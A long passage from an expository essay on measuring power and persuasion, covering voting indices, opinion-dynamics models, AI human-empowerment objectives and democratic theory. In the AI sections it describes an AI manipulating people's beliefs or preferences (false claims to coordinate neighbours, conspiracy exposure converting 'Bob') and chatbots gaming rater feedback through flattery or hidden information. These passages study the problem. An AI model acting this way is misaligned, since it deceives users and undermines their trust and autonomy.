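If Scalia realised what was happening, he could vote against his own wishes and always get what he wanted. Bovens and Beisbart reply that a voter's wishes are irrelevant to how much influence he has. Abizadeh defines power as the capacity to obtain what one might want. By that definition, this Scalia would be very powerful, so it would be wrong to interpret his negative score as a lack of power.

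### Inclinations and final decisions

In 1982, Hoede and Bakker had already separated what people are inclined to do from what they finally do. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2007), in *Influence Indices*, describe their index. Each person starts with an inclination to say yes (+1) or no (−1). An influence function, $B$, turns everyone's inclinations into everyone's decisions, and a rule, $gd$, turns those decisions into a group decision. For person $k$ in a group of $n$, the index is

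$$HB_k=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{i:\,i_k=+1} gd(Bi)$$

The sum covers every combination of inclinations, $i$, in which $k$ is inclined to say yes. Person $k$ scores 1 if the group says yes in all these cases, and 0 if it says yes in half of them.

Suppose one member of a committee of three always follows another and the third is independent. The leader and the follower always form a majority, so the leader scores 1 and the other two score 0. van den Brink, Rusinowska and Steffen (2011), in *Measuring Power and Satisfaction in Societies with Opinion Leaders*, reach the same conclusion by counting how often a change in a person's inclination would change the result. A change in the leader's inclination would change the result in all eight combinations of inclinations, while a change in either of the other members' inclinations would not change it in any of them.

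This follower would still score 0.5 on the D-measure, which is calculated by switching his vote, because he could defeat the leader by breaking away. The Hoede-Bakker index is calculated by switching his inclination, which he ignores when he votes. A loyal follower therefore has some power because he could break away, but he has none while he remains loyal.

Grabisch and Rusinowska's main criticism of the index is that it does not show how people influence one another. In the committee of three, for example, the leader scores 1 whether she leads one colleague or both. Grabisch and Rusinowska therefore add measures of one person's influence on another. The simplest is the share of all cases of initial disagreement between two people in which the second ends up deciding as the first was inclined to.

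One example shows that individuals' influences on someone don't always sum to their joint influence. A fourth person goes along with three others only if those three agree. Each of the three has an influence of 1/4 on him, but together they have an influence of 1. If he follows the majority of them instead, each has an influence of 3/4, and these add up to far more than 1. For the same reason, it can be impossible to say who changed someone's mind. If a man changes his decision and now agrees with two colleagues, either of them might have been enough, or it might have taken both.

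These models still differ from deliberation because followers act against their inclinations without necessarily changing them. In van den Brink and colleagues' example, the result matches the follower's inclination in four cases out of eight. If the leader had persuaded him, the result would match his new preference in all eight, and the follower would appear as successful as Braham's slave.

### From votes to views

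DeGroot's model represents changes in people's views directly. Each person has a view on a numerical scale and gives a weight to every view in the group, including her own, so that her weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces her view with her weighted average of everyone's current views.

Suppose that Maria gives a weight of 0.8 to her own view and 0.2 to Paul's, and that Paul gives 0.4 to Maria's view and 0.6 to his own. On a scale from 0 to 100, Maria's support for a new tax is 90 and Paul's is 30. Their views change as follows:

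| Round | Maria | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| start | 90 | 30 |
| 1 | 78 | 54 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| 3 | 71.3 | 67.4 |
| long run | 70 | 70 |

The final view is two-thirds of the way from Paul's starting point to Maria's. This holds wherever they start, so Maria's long-run influence is 2/3 and Paul's is 1/3. One can find these numbers without calculating every round. If $s_M$ and $s_P$ are their shares of influence, then

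$$s_M=0.8\,s_M+0.4\,s_P,\qquad s_M+s_P=1$$

Maria's influence is the weight she gives her own view times her own influence, plus the weight Paul gives her view times his influence. A person's influence therefore depends on who listens to them as well as how many people do.

People can influence others who never listen to them. Koster and Lindner (2007), in *Power in Social Influence Dynamics*, give an example with four people in which the fourth gives no weight to the first. But the fourth listens to the third, who listens to the first, and in the long run a quarter of the fourth person's view comes from the first person's starting view.

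People's views settle on a common view if everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and the views don't cycle endlessly. An endless cycle occurs, for example, when two people each keep adopting the other's view completely, so they swap views for ever.

Koster and Lindner also connect views to votes. They multiply a person's long-run influence on each voter by that voter's Banzhaf score, and add up the results:

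$$\psi_a=\sum_k \beta_k\,\bar w_{ka}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is voter $k$'s Banzhaf score and $\bar w_{ka}$ is the long-run influence of person $a$ on voter $k$. Person $a$ needn't have a vote. For example, if each member of a three-person committee has a Banzhaf score of 0.5, and a lobbyist's starting view makes up 30% of each member's final view, the lobbyist scores 3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. This is an advance for measuring persuasion, because Napel and Widgrén's sensitivity measure gave lobbyists no score.

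In another example, five people vote by majority, each with a Banzhaf score of 3/8. The first listens to nobody. The next three each give her a weight of 0.1 and divide the rest among themselves. The fifth neither listens to the others nor influences them. In the long run, the first voter completely determines the views of the next three, so her score is 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 and theirs are 0. The fifth keeps his 3/8.

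A score can exceed 1 because it is a rate of change. If the first voter becomes one percentage point more likely to favour a proposal, so do her three followers, and the chance that it passes rises by about 1.5 points. The calculation assumes that the four still vote independently, each with the same probability of voting yes, which is odd for people who have talked until they agree.

In the example, the first voter wins completely in the long run because she never listens and the discussion never ends. Her view makes up only 27% of each follower's view after three rounds, and 65% after ten. Stubbornness can be a source of power, but few meetings last long enough for a weight of 0.1 to become total control. Influence after a few rounds is a better guide for a single evening's discussion.

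### The Hu-Shapley authority measure

Views might also change in ways other than DeGroot's averaging. People might adopt the majority view among their friends, or change their minds only when several people agree. Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics*, look for a measure that works for many such processes. They generalise an idea that Hu and Shapley developed for yes-or-no decisions.

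In the model, everyone starts with a yes (1) or a no (0). Discussion then determines each person's final view, which can be a fraction. Calculating Maria's share in Paul's final view means starting with everyone at no and switching people to yes one at a time, in random order. Her share is the average amount by which her switch raises his final view. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

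The authority measure combines these shares. If $S_{ij}$ is person $j$'s share in person $i$'s final view, and a group that starts unanimously at 1 also ends at 1, then authority satisfies

$$a_j=\sum_i a_i\,S_{ij},\qquad \sum_j a_j=1$$

The definition is circular, because a person's authority is her influence on other people weighted by their authority. But under Milchtaich and colleagues' assumptions, the equations have exactly one solution. With DeGroot's averaging, the shares are the weights, so Maria again gets 2/3 and Paul 1/3. If people instead adopt the majority view among their neighbours in a network, after one round each person's authority is proportional to her number of neighbours.

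Milchtaich and colleagues show that this is the only measure that satisfies three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The authorities add up to a fixed total, which is the final view that everyone reaches when everyone starts at yes.
- **Symmetry:** Authority doesn't depend on people's names. If two people exchange positions in the process, they exchange authority.
- **Marginality:** A person's authority depends only on how much her starting view changes people's final views, with each effect weighted by the authority of the person affected. If these weighted effects are the same in two processes, so is her authority.

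The first two conditions fix the total and rule out favouritism, so the result depends mainly on the third. The proof begins by treating the average of everyone's final views, weighted by authority, as a single outcome to which everyone contributes. A slight variation on an earlier theorem of Young's shows that the Shapley value is the only way to divide such an outcome that satisfies all three conditions. Each person's authority must therefore equal her Shapley value in the weighted average, which is what the equations above require.

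The marginality axiom is attractive if one cares about influence on influential people, but under it, someone whom many people listen to can have no authority. Suppose a columnist listens to nobody, a teacher listens to the columnist, and a class of pupils listens to the teacher. The columnist has all the authority and the teacher has none, because nobody she influences has any. If the pupils are about to vote on something, this badly underestimates her power.

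Authority also doesn't measure how much people change their minds. Suppose Maria and Paul become much more stubborn, so that she gives him a weight of only 0.02 and he gives her 0.04. Their authorities are still 2/3 and 1/3, but in the first round Paul's view rises from 30 to only 32.4, rather than 54. Milchtaich and colleagues say that the ratios between people's authorities are what matter, and authority is best understood as a ranking within one group. It doesn't measure persuasive capacity, which depends on how far someone could shift an audience's views.

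### Groups that do not influence each other

A group is "autonomous" if the starting views of outsiders have no effect on its members' final views. When two autonomous groups have no members in common, Milchtaich and colleagues treat each group separately, because they see no meaningful way to compare the authority of people in different groups.

The equations do not determine how total authority is divided between groups that have no influence on each other. Suppose that Maria and Paul are one group, and that Rosa and Sam, who have equal influence on each other, are another. Giving the first pair 90% of the total authority, so that Maria has 0.6 and Rosa 0.05, satisfies the equations. So does giving that pair 10%, so that Maria has about 0.07 and Rosa 0.45. Authority is influence on people with authority, so without influence between the groups, there is no basis for comparing authority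 in one with authority in the other.

Koster and Lindner's example with five voters contains two such groups, since neither the first voter nor the fifth listens to anyone. They can still compare these two voters, with scores of 1.5 and 0.375, because both affect the result of the same vote, which provides a common unit. Comparing people who influence separate audiences requires either an outcome that both audiences affect or a convention for valuing changes in different people's views.

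### What the measures require and leave out

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who influences whom, which is rarely clear from voting records. Bovens and Beisbart return to the original version of Wilmers' example, in which at least four of the five voters agree. They assume the first voter influences the other four, the second influences the three after her, and so on. The D-measures are then 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. But the votes are equally consistent with the reverse order of influence, which would give the last voter the most power and the first none.

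Even with a known order, the fourth voter's score depends on how the fifth would respond to combinations of votes that never occur. Bovens and Beisbart give these combinations a tiny probability and let it shrink to zero. Depending on how they do this, the fourth voter's score can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

Koster and Lindner interpret the same votes as coming from a bloc of four and an independent fifth voter, and calculate a score of 3/8 for all five. This interpretation doesn't fit Wilmers' example, in which each voter is the lone dissenter equally often. With a fixed bloc, the dissenter would always be the same person. The mistake is easy to make because many different networks can produce broad agreement.

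Further evidence can help show who leads. If Thomas always votes after Scalia, he can't be leading him. Better still, one could change Scalia's vote experimentally and see whether Thomas follows. Bovens and Beisbart add that influence may vary with the issue. Colleagues who copy Scalia on economic questions might vote against him on moral ones, and he would then need a separate score for each kind of issue.

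Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, avoids the problem by not using causal information, which he says is often very difficult to obtain. He measures how often a voter could join a group of a given size that could change the result. In eight of the twelve combinations in Wilmers' example, a voter could reverse the result with one ally, so the voters are no longer powerless. The method also works for people who vote alike because they share views. But if five people always vote alike, the leader gets the same scores as her followers, so the method can't detect persuasion.

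The measures based on networks let preferences change, but they also treat people's openness to one another as a fixed input. Van den Brink and colleagues explicitly take who follows whom as given, and DeGroot's weights are the same in every round. In practice, people gain trust during discussion by making good points and lose it when they are caught in errors. If Maria impressed Paul and he raised her weight from 0.4 to 0.6, her long-run influence would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. An AI adviser's influence could grow in the same way if its users came to trust it more.

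Measures based on averaging also leave little room for new ideas. If Maria and Paul both start at 30, averaging keeps them at 30, even if their discussion produces an argument new to both. Milchtaich and colleagues' more general framework likewise assumes that a group that starts out unanimous ends with everyone holding the same view. It also assumes that making one person more favourable to a proposal never makes anyone else less favourable, which excludes arguments that backfire.

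Finally, none of the measures distinguishes a good argument from a deception. Paul might give Maria a weight of 0.4 because she reasons well, because he is too lazy to check her claims, or because she is a skilled liar, and her influence would be 2/3 in each case. This is defensible as a description of who affected the outcome, since lies can change votes just as facts can. But the models assume that Maria pulls Paul towards her view equally strongly whatever that view is. That assumption fits a skilled liar better than an honest person with good evidence. Anna's accurate figures could persuade Ben to support the closure but would have been little use for persuading him to oppose it. Someone willing to invent figures could have argued successfully for either side, and would therefore have had more power over Ben than Anna did, even if the two would have changed his mind equally often about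 this street.

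## Measures that range over many possible goals

Another way to avoid taking preferences as given is to list many goals that a person might have, estimate how well she could attain each one, and combine the estimates into a score. If the list is long enough, the score depends little on what she wants now or who persuaded her to want it. Researchers have proposed human power metrics of this kind as objectives for AI systems. An AI system that acts to keep people's scores high should leave them able to pursue their goals, whatever those turn out to be.

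### A human power metric

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) deliberately avoid inferring what people currently want because, they argue, people's goals change, different goals can produce the same behaviour, and predictions of goals remain uncertain. Ben's initial opposition to closing the street, for example, could come from concern for the shops, a love of driving or a dislike of Anna. The AI system still needs a model of what Ben would do under each possible goal, but it doesn't need to identify which one he has.

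The formulas below come from the successor paper, Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability to attain it from the current state $s$ is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

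Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways things might go, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the value of goals that take longer to reach. $C_g$ is therefore roughly the probability that she would attain $g$ if she wanted it. Her individual power, in bits, is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

Someone who can choose freely among $k$ goals scores $\log_2 k$ bits. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated decisions. Two separate yes-or-no choices allow four combinations, so they score 2 bits, 1 for each choice. The exponent $\zeta$ gives weight to reliability. With $\zeta=2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while one who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 0.

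If we ignore delay, the possible goals in Anna's committee are "street closed" and "street open". The metric averages over the goals that other people might have, so Ben and Clara each vote yes half the time, as in Banzhaf's calculation. Anna then gets whichever result she wants with probability 0.75.

| Situation | $C$ for "closed" | $C$ for "open" | Anna's power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
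| Anna has one of three votes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The street will close whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta=2$ partly because it puts complete control and pure chance equally far from zero. With $\zeta=1$, the sum for Anna's single vote would be 1.5, the same as her average menu size in Basteck and Lojkine's framework.

Unlike a count of options, the metric allows for people's cognitive limits. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With 19 options, each leading to a different goal, she scores 2.4 bits. With 100 options, she makes so many mistakes that her score falls to 1.5 bits. An AI system that maximised her power by this metric would therefore offer her about 19 options.

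To guide an AI system that deals with many people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},\qquad \xi>0$$

This formula strongly protects people with little power. With $\xi=1$, two people with 1 bit each give $P=0$. If one of them loses her only yes-or-no choice and drops to 0 bits, $P$ is negative however powerful the other becomes. The full objective also averages over time and uncertainty.

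The experimental evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a human from one part. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test did not include any attempts at persuasion.

### What the score does when someone changes their mind

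Suppose Anna persuades Ben that the street should close. He still has a 0.75 chance of success whether he wants it closed or open, so his score stays at 0.17. The same would be true if Anna had hypnotised him. Her score doesn't rise either, because the metric still averages her chances over both of Ben's possible goals.

This is a reasonable description of what Ben can do, but it is less satisfactory for people who could never come to want something else. A man brought up never to question his ruler may have a high score if only his own convictions stop him from rebelling, because the metric is based on what he would do if he had a rebellious goal. But Braham and Holler would say that rebelling was never one of his options.

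Heitzig and Potham mention a possible compromise, in which the AI system learns about people's actual goals and gives likelier goals more weight in the sum. Persuasion could then raise a person's score without giving them any more control. Suppose the street will certainly close, and the AI system assigns equal probability to Ben wanting each result. The weighted average of $C^2$ is 0.5, or −1 bit. If the system talks Ben into wanting the closure, so that the probability of this goal rises to 0.9, the average becomes 0.9, or −0.15 bits. Ben's score has risen because he now probably wants what was going to happen anyway, so Braham's contented slave would score well on this version too.

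The metric does respond to a person's beliefs about how to attain a goal. The 2025 version uses two estimates of her chances. Her own estimate, which may rest on mistakes, guides what she does. The AI system then estimates how often that behaviour would succeed, and only this second estimate enters the score. Suppose the ballot paper asks whether the street should stay open, and someone wrongly tells Ben that "yes" is a vote for the closure. He will now vote against his own wishes, whatever they are, and will get what he wants only if both colleagues vote for it. His chance is 0.25 for each goal, and his score falls from 0.17 to −3 bits until the mistake is corrected.

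This is an advantage over the D-measure and the authority measure, which treat a lie and an accurate figure alike if they change the same votes. But the advantage depends on how the goals are described. If the goals are "closed" and "open", the shop figures that changed Ben's mind have no effect on his score. Now suppose that closing the street would help the shops, and that the goals are "the shops do well" and "the shops do badly". Before he heard the figures, Ben would have voted the wrong way for either goal. Afterwards he votes the right way, and his chance of attaining each rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which the metric counts as a large gain in power.

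A list of goals can also favour particular outcomes. If it contains "closed to cars", "quiet" and "safe for children" but only one goal that an open street would satisfy, a resident with no say scores 1.6 bits when the closure is certain and 0 when it is certain to fail. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the score and invites manipulation. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal as one remedy.

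### False beliefs that increase measured power

A false belief doesn't always reduce a person's score. For example, ten neighbours might each be willing to help build a playground only if they expected the other nine to help. If an AI system falsely told each of them that the others had already agreed, all ten might turn up, and the playground would give them options they wouldn't otherwise have had.

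Heitzig and Potham admit that their objective could encourage an AI system to give people incorrect beliefs about each other's behaviour where correct beliefs would make people's goals harder to attain. They list "potential strategic manipulation of human beliefs" among the possible consequences, but they are not sure that it is undesirable, since the system would do it only when it increased total human power. They also suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI system predicts. The penalty seems necessary, because a system that people cannot trust to tell them the truth has power over them that their own power scores don't measure.

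Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that they did not study one person's capability to influence other people's goal attainment and power, which they leave to future work. This limitation matters more for Anna than the previous one. One could measure her power by calculating how much Ben's score depends on what she does. That measure would count her as powerful if she could mislead him about the ballot paper, but it would miss her success in changing what he wants.

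### When an AI system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, keep people's actual preferences in the model but let an AI system change them. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which a system takes actions, the world changes, and a fixed reward function assigns a value to each step. In their version the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. An action $a$ can change both the state of the world and the person:

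$$(s,\theta)\ \xrightarrow{\ a\ }\ (s',\theta')\quad\text{with probability}\quad \mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

The value of the step is $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, so the same person can value the same action differently at different times.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this at first, and values each exposure at −100. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each one at +100. Suppose the system exposes him four times in a row:

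| Preferences used to judge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −400 |
| Bob's later preferences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Bob's preferences at each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

His original preferences imply that the system should never show him such material, even after he has come to like it, while his later preferences imply that it should always do so, even at the start. Judging each step by the preferences he has at the time also favours converting him, because the later gains soon outweigh the initial loss.

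Earlier preferences are not always the better guide, although most people would side with the original Bob. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, judging by his initial preferences would lead the system to keep him one, and to win him back if he lost interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His initial preferences favour an AI system that pushes him into this life, although he will hate it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers might describe influence that can seem desirable, as when a teenager dreads piano lessons and later loves them. The mathematics therefore can't determine which preferences should count.

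Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. One of them, which resembles Lukes's standard, evaluates actions by the preferences people would have had without the AI system. This gives up any improvement the system might bring about. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

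The choice matters in practice because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. People rate an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare this training to judging by later preferences. A chatbot trained this way can earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

The model also defines an AI system as influencing a person if her cognitive states follow a different course, or have different probabilities, than they would if the system did nothing. This definition counts the change in Ben's mind that the human power metric misses, but it gives only a yes or a no and does not separate preferences from beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change in what someone values, but they doubt that existing methods can reliably tell the two apart. The definition could therefore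 count both accurate and invented figures as influence on Ben, without distinguishing them.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people want, so a rule that usually recommends doing nothing is of little use. Their workshop paper instead sketches limits on how preferences may change. It represents beliefs and preferences separately, and also separates what the AI system does from how its designers arrange the interaction. An AI system should try to improve people's well-being subject to five constraints:

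- **Inner coherence:** It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** The person should not, at the end, strongly regret how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
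- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future, including her ability to revise her beliefs and preferences.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because by the end he is happy to be a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity might protect him if the theories are false. It also distinguishes Anna's figures from invented ones, unlike Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence.

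Bounded influence comes closest to a measure of persuasion. If $\pi$ is the AI system's policy and $\pi_0$ is the baseline, the influence at time $t$ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Kanwal and Tran limit both the sum of these distances over time and the distance at any one time. Suppose Ben's support for the closure would stay at 30 out of 100 without the AI system. If good evidence raises it to 50 for ten rounds, the sum is 200. If a lie raises it to 50 for one round before he sees through it, the sum is 20. The limit on the sum therefore restricts lasting persuasion more than a deception that soon fails, even when the lasting change is well founded. The limit at each time applies to the distance from the baseline, not to the change since the previous round,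 so it doesn't restrict the speed of change, which Kanwal and Tran intend it to do. And because the formula compares averages, the measured influence would be zero for a system equally likely to move Ben up or down by 20 points.

Some of these problems have technical solutions, such as comparing whole probability distributions instead of averages. Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the baseline, the distance and the permitted amounts of influence open. A chatbot that persuades as well as a good tutor would have no measured influence compared with the tutor, but a great deal compared with minimal intervention.

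If a chatbot changes Ben's mind about the street, the human power metric can show whether he can still get what he wants, and Carroll and colleagues' definition can show whether the chatbot affected what he wants. He may have full control over the result even if his preference came entirely from the chatbot. Kanwal and Tran's distance measures the size of the chatbot's effect, but only for the policy it actually follows. A chatbot that could easily have moved Ben by 40 points but gave him a neutral summary might score zero. To measure its persuasive capacity, one would have to compare where Ben would end up if it argued as well as it could for the closure with where he would end up if it argued as well as it could against it.

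## Whether changing someone's mind with reasons is power over them

Most measures of influence would give Anna's accurate figures and a liar's invented ones the same score if both changed Ben's mind. Whether they should do so depends on what, if anything, is wrong with having more influence than other people, and philosophers of democracy disagree about that.

### Persuasion as indirect power

In a 2015 essay on what democracy is, the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect power. Anna has direct power through her own vote and indirect power through her effect on how Ben and Clara vote. If power is a capacity to make a difference to an outcome, it seems arbitrary to exclude indirect power.

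Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, treats persuasion as a way of gaining extra votes. A candidate who wins over thousands of people has far more influence through the campaign than through her own ballot. Méndez counts only changes in how people vote, so it adds nothing to give someone a better reason to vote as she already intended, or an idea she would have supported anyway. Persuaders get credit only for the people they persuade directly. If an adviser persuades a pundit, who then persuades three other people, the adviser gets credit for one vote and the pundit for three.

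Méndez adopts this rule so that the pundit's reputation depends on the advice she chooses to follow. The rule is odd as a measure of power, because an adviser whom the pundit always obeys could decide all four votes. Koster and Lindner's score, which tracks influence through a whole network, would give the adviser credit for those votes.

Several people can have power over the same result, which answers the worry that treating persuasion as power counts votes twice. The worry is that if Anna has all three votes in a committee of three, it is unclear what Ben and Clara have left, even though their votes remained their own, since together they could still have defeated the closure. On the D-measure, Scalia scores 0.9 and Thomas 0.5 in a single decision. Similarly, Anna can have power over Ben's vote because she can persuade him, and Ben has power over it because he can refuse.

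Goldman also distinguishes conditional power, which depends on particular circumstances such as what other people want, from unconditional power, which doesn't. Anna's power over Ben's vote was conditional because it depended on Ben caring about the shops and on the figures being good. A liar wouldn't have needed good figures. So even those who count all persuasion as power have a reason to record what that power depended on.

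### Leaving the listener in charge

Philip Pettit, a philosopher known for his republican theory of freedom, thinks people can influence one another's choices without dominating one another. He defines domination as an unchecked ability to interfere in someone's choices, and offering reasons that a listener can take or leave is not interference. Ben could have checked Anna's figures, ignored them or voted no regardless. If she had threatened to get him thrown off the committee, she would have attached a penalty to voting no. The old formula, getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do, fits both the argument and the threat. Pettit's distinction explains why only the threat seems objectionable.

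But a liar's listeners can also accept or reject what they hear. Pettit answers that deception is a form of interference because it misrepresents the options. Ben would be choosing between the two streets the liar described, not the two he could actually have. This answer is convincing for outright lies, but it doesn't settle whether merely leaving things out is also interference.

Pettit's theory also implies that people can be vulnerable to an honest persuader, because someone with the ability to interfere can dominate others without using it. Suppose the committee's chair alone decides which studies the members see. Even if she is scrupulous, the members depend on her staying that way. By Pettit's standard this looks like domination, although every reason she has offered so far was a good one. A second source of information would protect the members better than her good character does.

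### Equal opportunity with unequal results

Even if Anna doesn't dominate Ben, she had more influence on the decision than he did, and many democrats think citizens should have equal influence. But Estlund writes in *Political Quality* that he knows of no democratic theorist who regrets the extra influence of people who offer good reasons to listeners who appreciate them. Either this inequality is compatible with equal respect for everyone, in which case unequal influence is not disrespectful in itself, or good arguments are disrespectful too.

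The usual response is to require equal opportunity for influence. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, rejects this view but sets out the main arguments for it. One is that political power is an ability, so equal power is equal opportunity. Harry Brighouse offers another, comparing Julian, an enthusiast for public life, with Sandy, who prefers to work on his psychic talents. Julian has more influence, but Sandy has no complaint, because he chose to spend his time on something else. Niko Kolodny likewise holds that people should have equal opportunities for influence, whatever the results of using them. By this standard, there is nothing wrong with Anna's success if Ben and Clara had the same opportunity to persuade her.

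It is harder to say when two people have the same opportunity. Brighouse wants to insulate politics from inequalities of income and wealth. The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson want participants to have equal resources for deliberation. But if Anna is a trained barrister and Clara is shy, they have very different prospects even with equal speaking time.

Méndez proposes that when a group deliberates and then takes a majority vote, only attributes useful for the group's shared goal should be allowed to affect members' influence. In the main example, three campers want a dry place to cook before a storm arrives. The one who checked the forecast suggests tying a tarpaulin directly to the branches, and a rock climber suggests stretching it between two poles. The third, an engineer, thinks the poles will do more to stop water collecting on the tarpaulin, so the climber's plan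 wins 2–1. The climber's extra influence is permissible because the idea was useful. If the engineer had chosen by the campers' skin colour, the group would have violated equal opportunity.

Under this standard, Anna's knowledge of a similar street can justify her having extra influence, but her confident manner can't, unless it somehow helps the committee reach its goal. Méndez concedes that the standard may be impossible to meet in practice, and suggests getting closer to it through better education and moderators who stop talkative people from dominating.

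The standard also relies on listeners to judge which contributions are useful, and a manipulator can distort that judgement. Méndez replies that people who keep undermining a shared goal find it hard to hide their record. In one of Plato's dialogues, the orator Gorgias claims to be better than doctors at persuading patients to take their medicine, but the patients can find out over time whether following him makes them well. This reply works when people deal with the same speaker repeatedly and can observe the results, as the committee could by comparing the shops' takings a year later with what Anna led it to expect. Voters in a single referendum, however, may never discover that someone misled them. And a record of accurate predictions would not show whether Clara was right to give more weight to children's safety, because she changed her mind about what mattered.

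In *Democratic Deliberations, Equality of Influence, and Pragmatism*, Baker (1998) argues that even free and equal deliberation about the common good can leave the same minority losing every vote. Defenders of equal opportunity could reply that the minority had its chance and failed to convince anyone, which is fair if the majority listened. But an equal right to speak doesn't enable the minority to change anyone's mind if the majority ignores its arguments however good they are, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight in DeGroot's model. Repeated defeat is a good reason to check whether the majority is ignoring the minority's arguments, though it doesn't prove it.

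### Equal use of influence

Wodak thinks political equality requires people to actually have equal influence, and supports this with a case from Australia. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens could vote in federal elections but, unlike other citizens, were not legally required to. Overall turnout was about 95%. Reliable figures for First Nations citizens are hard to find, but scholars have attributed significantly lower participation to the exemption. Suppose two groups of 1,000 citizens have the same right to vote, but 950 people vote in one group and only 500 in the other. The groups have the same opportunity for influence, but the first casts nearly twice as many votes. Wodak concludes that the exemption made First Nations citizens less politically equal without giving them less opportunity for influence.

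One could object that the law was wrong only because it discriminated by race. Wodak asks what would happen if the state chose at random which citizens had a duty to vote. Those without the duty would tend to have less influence, and Wodak thinks they could still complain of political inequality, though not of discrimination. This example is less convincing than the real one, because anyone without the duty could still vote. The real law seems worse partly because of its purpose. Historians whom Wodak cites say legislators worried about a backlash if Aboriginal voters appeared to affect an election result.

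Wodak argues more generally that the state should treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. Two people are not equal coauthors of a book if both could have contributed but only one did. On this view, equality depends on whether people use their influence equally, which gives the state a democratic reason to make voting compulsory.

Equal influence seems absurd as a requirement for discussion, where passionate or persuasive citizens have more influence than others, because it might require the state to silence Anna until Ben catches up. Wodak replies that equal influence is a principle for regulating how the state treats citizens, and that it requires less of the state outside the ballot box. Anna would then do nothing wrong by being persuasive, although an official who let only her speak would. This makes the view more plausible, but it leaves equal influence with little guidance to give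 about persuasion, since no law can get everyone to change the same number of minds in the way that it can get nearly everyone to cast one vote.

The dispute affects which measure one needs. Someone who wants equal opportunity has to measure what each person could do, including people who stay silent, while someone who agrees with Wodak also has to measure the influence people actually have.

### When equality makes decisions worse

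Estlund objects that equal influence can lead to worse decisions. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, as does a vote without discussion. He compares two debates. In one, the first side speaks for 60 minutes and the second for 50. In the other, each side has two minutes. The short debate is more equal, but an onlooker would probably learn much more from the long one.

Estlund distinguishes input, the absolute amount that someone contributes, from influence, which he defines as that person's share of the total. He measures input in money for simplicity, but minutes of speaking time illustrate the idea:

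| Arrangement | Anna | Ben | Clara | Anna's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| everyone gains | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| only Anna gains | 20 | 2 | 2 | 83% |

He assumes that decisions improve with more total input if inequality stays the same, and with more equality if the total stays the same. He also assumes that an increase in inequality does more harm than good unless those who gain share their gains with everyone who has less. These assumptions imply his "Epistemic Difference Principle", that no departure from equality can improve decisions unless everyone gains input. The arrangement in which only Anna gains is therefore worse than equal time. The one in which everyone gains may be better, but it could also be worse if the harm from Anna's larger share outweighs the benefit of the 34 extra minutes.

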